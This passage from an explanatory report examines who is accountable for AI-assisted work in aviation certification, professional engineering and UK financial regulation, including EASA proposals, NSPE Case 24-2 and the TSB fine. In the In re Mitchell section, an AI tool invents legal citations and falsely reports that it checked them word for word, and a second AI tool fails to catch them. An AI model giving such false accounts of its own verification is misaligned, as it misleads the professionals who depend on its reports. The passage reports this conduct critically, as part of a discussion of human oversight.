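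A million simulated aircraft flying in real time could complete the required hours in about four months, but the result would apply only to the simulator. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹, the developers would also have to show that the simulator models rare events correctly, such as an unusual pattern of ice on two sensors, and that it includes rare events nobody has thought of.

### What certification uses instead

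Certification therefore relies heavily on the design of the whole aircraft, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Suppose either of two computers breaks down once in 100,000 hours. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

A second computer protects against worn-out parts but not against a programming error, because two computers with the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. To guard against programming errors, designers can use different programs in the two computers, or add a much simpler device that blocks dangerous commands whatever the main program does.

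Level A of DO-178C describes how much evidence developers must produce for the software: requirements traced to code, independent reviews, tests and coverage. The standard does not use a calculated failure rate for software. Developers can sometimes replace tests with mathematical proof, which covers every input. Proof may suit language models well, because a model could write the proof and a small conventional program could check it. The company would then need to qualify only the checking program.

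Nobody can show from this evidence that a given program meets 10⁻⁹. The case for relying on it is its very good safety record over decades of use. It also gives little protection against wrong requirements. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down on the basis of a single sensor. False readings from that sensor contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, so more thorough verification against those requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

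### What EASA proposes for AI systems

DO-178C depends on engineers being able to trace behaviour to requirements, which they can't do for a system that learned its behaviour from data. EASA has proposed a replacement for this part of the evidence in two documents. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, from November 2025, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU AI Act. In June 2026, EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper (EASA, 2026), where it explores ideas for later rules. Concept papers aren't binding, but by 2023 EASA was already applying the first two issues to certification projects through special conditions attached to individual products.

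EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. The examples here are only illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts sensor data in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person who makes the decision | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
| 2 | Acts automatically while a person oversees it | Steers around a storm, and the pilot can override it |
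| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement | Flies a cargo drone along its route |

The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2, and Issue 03 adds Level 3. The amount of evidence depends on the level and on how much damage a failure could do.

Developers must also define the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, explains that EASA uses the domain as a substitute for traceability. Although engineers can't trace an output to a rule, they can tell whether the system was operating in the conditions for which they tested it. EASA accepts that nobody can check every possible input, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within known limits.

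One possible use of AI is a camera system that helps an aircraft find the runway. Suppose that rain falls during 20% of landings in its declared domain, but only 50 of its 10,000 test images show rain. The system finds the runway in 99.9% of the dry images and 80% of the wet ones. Its score on the test set is

0.995 × 99.9% + 0.005 × 80% = 99.8%,

but in service it would succeed only

0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 80% = 95.9%

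of the time. The failure rate would be about 20 times what the test suggested. EASA therefore wants evidence that the data match the domain, as well as a good score. Developers must keep the training and test data separate, record where the data came from, and show that the system copes with examples it has never seen. EASA calls this learning assurance.

Deciding what belongs in the domain is hard. EASA's guidelines define the concepts but don't explain how to apply them, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, offers developers a method.

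According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation-training press, EASA also plans to place initial limits on how critical an AI system's job can be, and to forbid safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers would train a new version on the ground and introduce it as a controlled change. This avoids a problem that banks face with commercial language models, which can change when the supplier releases an update.

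Issue 03 would also let a system that clearly makes flying safer qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, as mefby describes, unless a failure would be catastrophic. This is reasonable, because a strict standard that keeps a useful collision warning out of the cockpit may lead to deaths. But developers have to estimate the benefit before the system has much of a record, and they benefit from a high estimate. EASA would have a board judge these claims, and developers could collect evidence by running the system alongside normal operations without letting it affect them.

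### The person watching

EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants authorities to ask how the system alerts people, how they can override it and recover, and whether they can realistically do their part when something goes wrong. A pilot who has watched a system steer correctly for 400 hours may need several seconds to recognize a mistake, a delay that automation bias makes worse, and may not have that long near the ground.

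At Level 3 the person may be far away or absent. Issue 03 describes remote oversight, in which someone steps in only after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system monitors the AI. Remote oversight fails if the AI doesn't detect its own mistake and no separate monitor raises the alarm. Delegated oversight raises the same question as one model reviewing another, which is whether both will make the same mistakes. A monitor trained on the same dry-weather images as the runway camera system would probably also fail in rain.

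### Whether language models are covered

The NPA covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, but not language models. EASA's announcement, reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, leaves generative AI for a later extension. Issue 03 does include language models. According to mefby, it allows for off-the-shelf models, but only in jobs of limited criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance.

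The limit makes sense given what EASA wants to know about data. Suppliers of commercial language models seldom disclose all their training data, so an aircraft manufacturer can't tell whether a model was trained on its test questions. A domain is also hard to define for a system that accepts any text, though a narrower job makes this easier. For the model that reads flap-test logs, the company could specify one log format, one test rig and a maximum length, and have ordinary software reject everything else.

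However, that model would not run on the aircraft, and Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show EASA's work on AI-based tools as a strand separate from the rulemaking and the concept paper. For a company that wants to use a language model to write or test flight software, the September principle and DO-330 therefore matter more than either proposal.

### Objections and progress

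The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to the authority that EASA would allow AI. It told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This position would rule out much of Level 2. The association considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such work because nobody can follow how they reach a decision. It also points out that an AI system may produce a made-up answer outside its domain without a warning to the pilot.

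The demand for sole authority goes further than current practice, since the flight-control computers on many airliners already block commands that would stall the aircraft. But engineers wrote the rules those computers follow and can trace a blocked command to one of them. The association's objection to opaque systems is therefore stronger than its objection to automatic action in general. EASA replaces tracing with a declared domain and evidence about data, but there is still little experience to show how well this works. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

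Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, so the association's view may not be typical of the comments as a whole. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, which would fit the general framework into the existing rules for airworthiness, flight operations, air traffic control and other fields, but it had not appeared by that date. Consultation on Issue 03 ended on 12 August, and EASA still labels the document a proposal on its website.

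Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. In August 2025 the European standards body EUROCAE opened a draft for comment, titled *Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI* (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). As of June 2026, the standard was due to be published at the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

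As its title indicates, ED-324 is about products that contain AI, so it may not settle how to qualify a language model that helps engineers build them. ELISA's slides also list a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Charrier concludes that a person has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

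## The engineer's seal: personal responsibility for AI-assisted design

Before a contractor builds a bridge or a water treatment plant in the United States, a state-licensed professional engineer usually has to sign the design documents and mark them with a personal seal. If an AI tool produced part of the design, the engineer is responsible for that part too. How well this protects the public depends on whether the engineer can find the tool's mistakes.

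### What the seal certifies

An engineer's seal certifies that the engineer was in responsible charge of the work, but it doesn't guarantee that the design is free of errors. NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines responsible charge in its model law as "direct control and personal supervision", according to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers. Each state has its own definition. The Alabama Administrative Code, for example, adds "legal responsibility" for the work.

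North Carolina's rule is more detailed. The state's licensing board recently removed the word "employee" from it, as NCBELS's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) explains. The rule now depends on what the engineer knew and controlled, whoever did the drafting, which makes it easier to apply to software. Training slides from NCDOT (2026), the state's transportation department, list what the engineer must do:

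- have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it;
- know its scope, limitations and special requirements;
- have the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress, as well as at the end;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

The last requirement is a good test of AI-assisted work. If a city official asks why a column is 400 mm wide and the engineer can only answer that the software chose the width, the engineer was not in responsible charge.

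States disagree about whether a thorough review at the end is enough. According to NSPE, an engineer who reviews finished drawings without having been involved in the design is not in responsible charge. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* allows an engineer either to make the engineering decisions or to review and approve them. An engineer who receives a complete AI-generated design and checks every line would therefore not meet NSPE's standard, but might meet California's.

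The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* requires engineers to keep records showing that they personally directed and checked their subordinates' work. The state wrote this rule for human subordinates. For an AI tool, the equivalent would be a record of the instructions the engineer gave, which results they rejected and why.

### Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applies the idea of responsible charge to an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The board's opinions are advisory, and only a state can take away an engineer's licence.

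A client hired Engineer A to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site that A had observed for over a year. A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts had retired. A therefore used AI software to draft the report and an AI drafting tool to produce the plans and specifications. A had never used the drafting tool, which was new to the market.

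A checked the report carefully, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web to check that none of the text was copied, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that some dimensions did not line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

| What Engineer A did | The board's view |
|---|---|
| Used AI to draft the report, then checked it thoroughly | Acceptable |
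| Entered the client's private information without permission | Unethical |
| Left out citations of technical sources | Unethical |
| Used AI to draft the plans | Acceptable in itself |
| Gave the plans only a cursory review | Unethical, because A was not in responsible charge |
| Did not tell the client about the AI | No duty to disclose unless the contract requires it, but disclosure is good practice |

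The board compares an AI tool to an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints before the work starts, question the results, and accept them only after understanding them. The board had treated earlier software in much the same way. In Case 90-6 it allowed engineers to seal drawings made on computer-aided design systems. In Case 98-3 it objected to an engineer who offered to design facilities using a CD-ROM, without any experience of such work. The CD-ROM's advertisement promised that even someone who had never designed a highway could do it by pointing and clicking. Unlike that engineer, Engineer A had the necessary expertise but did not apply it to the plans.

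The board wants engineers to examine AI-generated work at least as closely as a person's, but an unfamiliar tool may need closer review. A supervisor who has worked with an intern for months knows which mistakes to expect, whereas Engineer A had no such experience with the drafting tool. The client found the report's introduction "exceptionally polished", but if a tool writes equally well when it is wrong, a reviewer can't use the quality of the writing to locate errors.

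Two other parts of the opinion are less convincing. The board treats entering the client's data into an open-source tool as almost the same as publishing it. But "open-source" describes who may use and change the software, and a firm can run such a tool on its own computers without sending data to anyone. The board also says in its discussion that the AI's large role warranted disclosure, then concludes that A had no duty to disclose it, so telling the client is the safer choice.

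### Guidance from Texas and the UK

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) also treats AI as a tool. Engineers in Texas may use it if they review its output, are already competent to do the project, and protect clients' confidential data. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate and made no new ones. The competence condition matters because it stops engineers from using AI to take on unfamiliar kinds of work, where they would be least able to spot a mistake.

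British surveyors, who value property and advise on leases and building costs, now have more specific duties under a mandatory standard that their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), introduced on 9 March 2026. RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard* says that surveyors must understand how AI systems fail, and that firms must assess in writing whether AI is the right tool and keep a written register. A firm also needs the client's written consent before it uploads confidential data, according to RICS's *Client information note*, whereas Engineer A did not get consent. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* says surveyors should check, for example, whether an AI summary of a lease has missed how an unusual break clause, which lets one side end the lease early, affects the client.

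The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE) represents engineers who design systems such as heating, ventilation and lighting. In November 2026 it published a position statement on AI, covering its opportunities, risks and safeguards (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*). In its summary, CIBSE emphasises professional accountability, human judgement and building safety. The working group behind the statement included engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and people from AI start-ups, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*. The UK has no general equivalent of the American seal, so principles like these rely mainly on engineers and their employers to apply them.

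### Will a competent reviewer find the error?

These rules all assume that a competent person who examines the work will usually notice its errors. If an AI tool makes a serious error in 2% of its outputs, a reviewer who catches 70% of those errors leaves 0.6% of outputs wrong, and one who catches 30% leaves 1.4%. A design can contain hundreds of calculations. If a project has 200 and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one error gets past the better reviewer is 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70%, compared with about 94% for the worse one.

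A more accurate tool can make the final result worse. If the tool's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the reviewer starts to trust it and catches 30% of errors instead of 70%, the error rate after review rises from 0.6% to 0.7%.

Reviewers may become less effective as errors become rarer. In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Looking for a wrong load in a table is a different task, but the reviewer also has to stay alert through many correct results.

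Automation bias makes this worse. In a trial reported in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six medical cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, scores on those fell by about 23 percentage points.

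Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar effect in business analysis in 2023. They gave management consultants a spreadsheet and interview notes and asked them to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but the notes held details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants working without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4.

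Engineers may do better or worse than doctors and consultants, and both experiments used models that are now old. But the experiments measured a weakness in people, which a newer model doesn't remove. Neither experiment supports assuming that training or professional skill is enough to protect a reviewer from a convincing mistake.

### How to catch more errors

One simple method is for reviewers to make their own rough estimate before they look at the AI's answer. Suppose a column supports 48 square metres of floor on each of five storeys, and the total load is 8 kN per square metre. The load at the bottom is about

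48 × 8 × 5 = 1,920 kN.

If the AI's table gives 1,152 kN, the engineer will notice the gap immediately. The missing 768 kN is exactly the load from two storeys, which suggests where the mistake is. An engineer who sees 1,152 first might check the multiplication, find that 48 × 8 × 3 is 1,152, and move on.

In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested methods of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did. However, participants liked them least, so a busy office may drop the practice unless someone enforces it.

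Extra reviewers also help, but less than one might expect. In an experiment published in 1999, Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked students to find them. Individuals found 63% on average, and groups of three found 83%. If the students' misses had been independent, the groups would have found 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. The students tended to miss the same errors, so a reviewer with different expertise is likely to add more than another with the same expertise.

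How a firm assigns corrections can also affect how many errors its reviewers catch. In a 2025 study by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. An engineering firm could therefore let the reviewer mark a problem and have someone else fix it, so that finding an error doesn't create more work for the reviewer. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it.

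Firms can also plant known errors to measure how many their reviewers catch, as in the bank's credit memo example. Layered checks by ordinary software, like those in the structural design system, can handle routine comparisons with design limits. The engineer then has more time for questions that software handles badly, such as whether the design uses the right loads and supports.

### In re Mitchell: one AI checks another

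The case of Brian Mitchell, a California patent attorney, shows what can happen when a professional leaves the checking to AI. Mitchell represented the firearms accessories maker Magpul in a dispute over ammunition magazines. He had to submit a chart explaining how the court should interpret ten terms in two patents. The chart needed support from the "intrinsic record", meaning the patents and the correspondence with the patent office that led to them.

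Mitchell uploaded the record and asked an AI tool to find supporting citations. He asked it to confirm that the quotations were word for word and then to double-check its work, and it reported that it had done both. He then gave the results to a second AI tool, which missed the errors and, as he told the judge, "compounded the problem". Only two of the 22 citations to the patents' descriptions were real, and none of the 26 to the correspondence were, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*. Magpul brought in other lawyers to lead the case.

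Mitchell corrected the chart within a day of the errors coming to light, and the court declined to impose sanctions. The US Patent and Trademark Office still publicly reprimanded him in July 2026. IP Update reports that he accepted that he had broken the office's rules on competence, diligence, misrepresentation and the administration of justice. In its order, the office faulted him for failing to understand AI's limitations and to verify the material before submitting it. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) describes the order as the office's first of this kind. In its guidance on AI, USPTO (2024) had already noted patent practitioners' view that people need to verify AI output.

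Mitchell tried to guard against errors by asking for three checks, but none of them reliably compared the quotations with the documents. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, focuses on why the second tool did not protect him. An ordinary program that searched the record for each quotation would have found the invented ones in seconds, much as FinVerify discards quotations that do not appear in the evidence. Mitchell would still have had to read the real passages himself to judge whether they supported his argument.

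An engineer who seals an AI-generated design because a second model approved it would make the same mistake. Engineers can delegate work, and NSPE's definition even allows other people to make engineering decisions under the engineer's supervision. But the engineer still has to know enough about the work to defend it, and a second model's approval doesn't provide that knowledge.

### What insurance covers

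Lucas (2026), in *AI won't sink A&E firms. Poor governance will*, argues that the seal keeps people accountable for every design decision. Lucas also argues that architecture and engineering firms can gain an advantage over competitors if they build their governance around the seal and explain it to clients.

Some insurers have been more cautious. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion like Berkley's would matter more to a design firm, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage rather than professional mistakes.

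If such an exclusion applies, the engineer is just as responsible for a faulty design, but there may be far less money to compensate the client. A firm should check how its policy defines AI, because many ordinary design programs now include AI. It should also be careful about promising more than reasonable care, because professional liability policies commonly exclude such promises. A firm that guarantees "error-free, AI-checked drawings" may have no cover for the guarantee.

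### Is it fair to hold one engineer responsible?

The case for the seal is that it prevents everyone involved from blaming someone else. Without it, the engineer could blame the software, the software company could point to its terms of use, and the client might never find out who approved the design. In a RICS article, Hookham thinks courts, regulators and clients are unlikely to accept "the AI made the mistake" as a defence. The seal also gives engineers a strong reason to refuse to approve work they haven't checked, because their licences are at stake.

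Courts have applied similar reasoning to lawyers who sign documents. In February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief containing citations that ChatGPT had invented. Although he had taken responsibility for it, the judge also fined two lawyers from another firm $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions* quotes her as writing that a competent attorney should know the ethical duties involved in "signing a court filing without checking it for accuracy".

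The case against the seal is that it can put the blame on an engineer who had no realistic chance of finding the error. Suppose an AI tool produces a design with 600 calculations in an afternoon, and an engineer needs ten minutes to check each one. A full check would take 100 hours. If the firm allows two working days, or 16 hours, the engineer can check 96 calculations, or 16%. At an error rate of 2%, the design contains about 12 errors. A random check of that size would find about two, even if the engineer caught every error in the calculations checked. Checking the most safety-critical calculations first would be much better, but about 500 would still go unchecked.

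Under the licensing rules, the engineer should refuse to seal this design. But an employee who refuses may lose a client or a job, while a colleague who signs quickly may seem more productive. AI increases the pressure to sign because it speeds up drafting far more than checking.

A recent decision in Delaware suggests one way to take this into account, which is to hold people responsible without punishing them equally. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated citations, but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute, though he still took responsibility for its errors.

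Licensing boards could do the same for engineers, and the seal would still show clearly who was responsible. But a lighter penalty does not prevent failures, so boards would also need to examine how much time firms allow for checking and whether engineers can refuse to sign without being punished. Supervision records like those New Jersey requires would help if they included the hours spent on review and the designs that engineers rejected.

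## UK finance: named managers and the TSB precedent

An engineer's seal covers one set of documents, which the engineer must know well enough to defend. British financial regulation makes a named manager responsible for a whole area of a firm's business, such as its computer systems. No manager could check everything, so the law requires them to take reasonable steps to keep their area within the rules. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's technology chief, who had relied on a supplier's assurance that a new system was ready. The regulator's reasoning is relevant to managers who buy AI from a vendor.

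### How the regime works

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, and it must set out in writing what that person is responsible for.

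A bad result is not enough to make a senior manager liable. Under the main statutory test, the regulator has to show that:

- the firm broke a rule;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

The original 2013 legislation would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament removed this requirement in 2016. A regulator can also penalise a senior manager for breaking a personal conduct rule. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, for example, requires managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

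The regime has no prescribed responsibility for AI, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, so each firm has to decide who is accountable for it. A bank could make its head of lending, chief risk officer or technology chief accountable for a model that drafts credit memos.

### How TSB's new system failed

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it onto a version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB hired SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, to build and run the new system. It also hired Carlos Abarca, a former chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, as its chief information officer.

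The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca describes a project that was repeatedly late. TSB missed its first target, November 2017, and publicly announced a new date almost a month before finishing its new plan. That plan included 15 principles for reducing risk, and in January 2018 TSB's risk staff warned that moving in April would mean departing from three of them.

TSB had already transferred a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. In October 2017 a group of executives, including Abarca, reported that testing had missed some of the defects and recovery had been too slow.

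TSB moved its remaining services over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did systems in all 550 branches. Some customers had trouble with payments and cards, and there were data breaches. TSB had no practical way to return to the Lloyds system. The PRA traced the technical faults mainly to problems with configuration, capacity and coding. Slaughter and May, the law firm that investigated for TSB, reported in 2019 that performance tests had covered only one of the two data centres that would run the platform.

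The disruption affected 1.9 million of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not resolve all the problems until December. Fraudsters exploited the confusion to scam some customers, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK financial regulators levy nearly £50 million in fines* (2022). Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts the bank's costs at £366 million and adds that the chief executive lost his job.

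In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. The Bank of England said the total would have been £69.5 million without a 30% discount for settling. The PRA found that TSB had relied too much on SABIS because both belonged to the same group.

### Why the PRA fined Abarca

SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, four of which it considered critical. Abarca asked SABIS for reassurance that the platform would perform as agreed. The decision to go ahead then took two weeks.

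| Date in April 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | SABIS asks its four critical subcontractors to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 | SABIS writes to Abarca with three confirmations and some tests unfinished |
| 10 | The fourth confirmation arrives, on the day TSB's board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds |
| 12 | TSB gives up the fallback |
| 17 | The remaining tests finish, and Abarca signs a statement that SABIS is ready |
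| 18 | The board considers a 972-page memo recommending the move |
| 20–22 | TSB moves to the new platform |

In its letter, SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" about the unfinished tests and that its subcontractors were "confident" in their equipment. The PRA considered these assurances partly "statements of good intention or expectations" rather than facts about completed work. All but one of the subcontractors' confirmations listed tasks or tests still to be done. Abarca knew that work was outstanding, but he did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it.

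The board's papers did not include the letter. The board relied on one paragraph in which Abarca said SABIS was prepared and concluded, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

The PRA also faulted Abarca for not having TSB formally reassess SABIS after the early services had problems. It wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". Abarca could not rely on the subcontractors' contracts meeting the PRA's outsourcing rules, because TSB also had to supervise the work.

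Abarca had helped to postpone the original move, and the PRA accepted that he believed TSB would not go ahead until it was ready. It made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness. Nevertheless, it decided that he had broken Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, because his conduct was outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. The PRA based the fine on 15% of his annual income:

0.15 × £777,357 ≈ £116,600.

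He paid £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling early. According to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, this was the first penalty for breaking the senior manager conduct rules.

Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The PRA concluded that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not show that an updated letter would have revealed the faults. SABIS might have sent another letter expressing confidence. The more useful criticism is that nobody challenged the first letter. TSB had plenty of paperwork, including more than 40 reports on the project by outside consultants.

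### A manager who relies on an AI vendor's tests

The PRA's decision concerned a conventional computer system, so applying it to AI is an inference. Suppose a bank's operations chief buys an AI agent that decides whether customers in financial difficulty can postpone loan payments. The vendor, which built the agent on another company's language model, reports 20 errors in 2,000 test cases, or 1%. The vendor is still testing the version the bank will use, but expects no problems. The operations chief tells the board that the vendor has confirmed the agent is ready.

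| What the PRA criticised at TSB | Likely equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|
| Relying on the supplier's expectations about unfinished tests | Launching without results for the version the bank will use |
| Not checking whether the supplier had questioned its subcontractors | Not asking whether the vendor tested the underlying model or just repeated its developer's scores |
| Not reassessing the supplier after early services had problems | Expanding a troubled pilot without reviewing whether the vendor can fix it |
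| Relying on contracts that met the rules | Treating a contractual promise of 99% accuracy as evidence of accuracy |
| Giving the board one paragraph | Giving the board the 99% figure without the test report |

The manager could check the vendor's figure without seeing inside the model. Suppose staff run the agent on 200 of the bank's own past cases and find nine wrong decisions. If the error rate were 1%, as the vendor claims, they would expect two, and the chance of nine or more would be about 0.02%. The vendor's figure almost certainly does not hold for this bank's customers, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 8%. At ten minutes a case, the check would take about 33 hours. A manager who skipped the check would struggle to argue that it was too much to expect, given the harm a wrong refusal can do to someone who can't pay.

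The reasonable level of assurance would depend on the launch. A bank can give an agent 1% of its cases and return them to staff if something goes wrong, so a small trial should need less evidence than TSB's move, which was practically irreversible. But SABIS was building a single platform, while an AI vendor may change its model every few months, so the manager would need new evidence after each important change.

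The vendor may refuse to explain how it tested the agent. TSB similarly had no direct contracts with SABIS's subcontractors, and the PRA treated this as a risk that the bank had to manage. A manager who can't get evidence of testing would be safer limiting what the agent may do, for example by having it recommend decisions for staff to approve. Staff could trust the recommendations too readily (automation bias), so the bank would also have to measure how many wrong ones they catch.

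If the manager had tested the agent on the bank's own cases, introduced it on a small scale and acted on early problems, a regulator would probably struggle to show a breach, even if the agent later failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

### What the FCA has told firms about AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised financial regulators for waiting to see how AI developed. It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on who is accountable for harm caused by AI and how much assurance senior managers need.

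The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. Mills made seven recommendations in *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which the FCA published in July. He expects AI systems to start transactions and carry out decisions within limits that people have agreed. According to the FCA's summary, one in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them.

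In his third recommendation, on autonomous systems, Mills advised the FCA to monitor how much autonomy firms give their AI and to clarify how the Senior Managers Regime applies when decisions are spread across several systems (Skadden, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, 2026). He also recommended clarifying the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

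Suppose the bank splits the work of the agent for postponing payments among three agents. The first reads the customer's documents and records her weekly income as monthly. The second correctly calculates from that figure that she can't afford the proposed new payments, and the third sends the refusal. If a different senior manager is responsible for each agent, the managers of the second and third can say that their systems worked, and the manager of the first can say that someone else should have checked the figure.

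Writing down who is responsible for what can settle some of these disputes. At TSB, two senior managers shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules, but the bank's records assigned the relationship with SABIS to Abarca. A bank that uses a chain of agents would also need to record who is responsible for the information passed between them.

In October, in *AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement. They cover governance and accountability, the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. The examples help firms apply existing rules and do not create new ones, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a reprint of a Latham & Watkins briefing.

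Wraight (2026) reports in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Some of the evidence came from AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms try out AI with the regulator's support. The FCA (2025) planned to start with two groups of about five to ten firms each. These firms applied to take part, so they may be more careful than most.

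At the bank with the payment agent, the weaknesses might look like this:

- **Testing:** the vendor changes the model in March, and nobody repeats the 200-case test.
- **Human review:** staff approve nearly every refusal, and nobody measures whether they would notice a wrong one.
- **Accountability:** the technology chief and the head of lending each assume that the other approved the launch.
- **Explanation:** the bank tells the customer only that she does not qualify. If it also told her which income figure it had used, she could point out that the figure was for one week.

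On 24 November the FCA addressed AI agents, reminding firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). It also warned that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

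That boundary limits the regime. If a technology company's assistant persuades someone to put her savings into a risky product, it may be unclear whether this is regulated advice. If it isn't, and the company is not otherwise regulated, the FCA may have no senior manager to hold responsible. Mills's first recommendation was to "secure and adapt" the boundary, though Skadden notes that he did not propose extending it immediately.

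### Can managers tell what is reasonable?

The FCA published its October examples before the committee's deadline, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects and that the main uncertainty remains. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) presents this as part of an "accountability gap" for senior managers.

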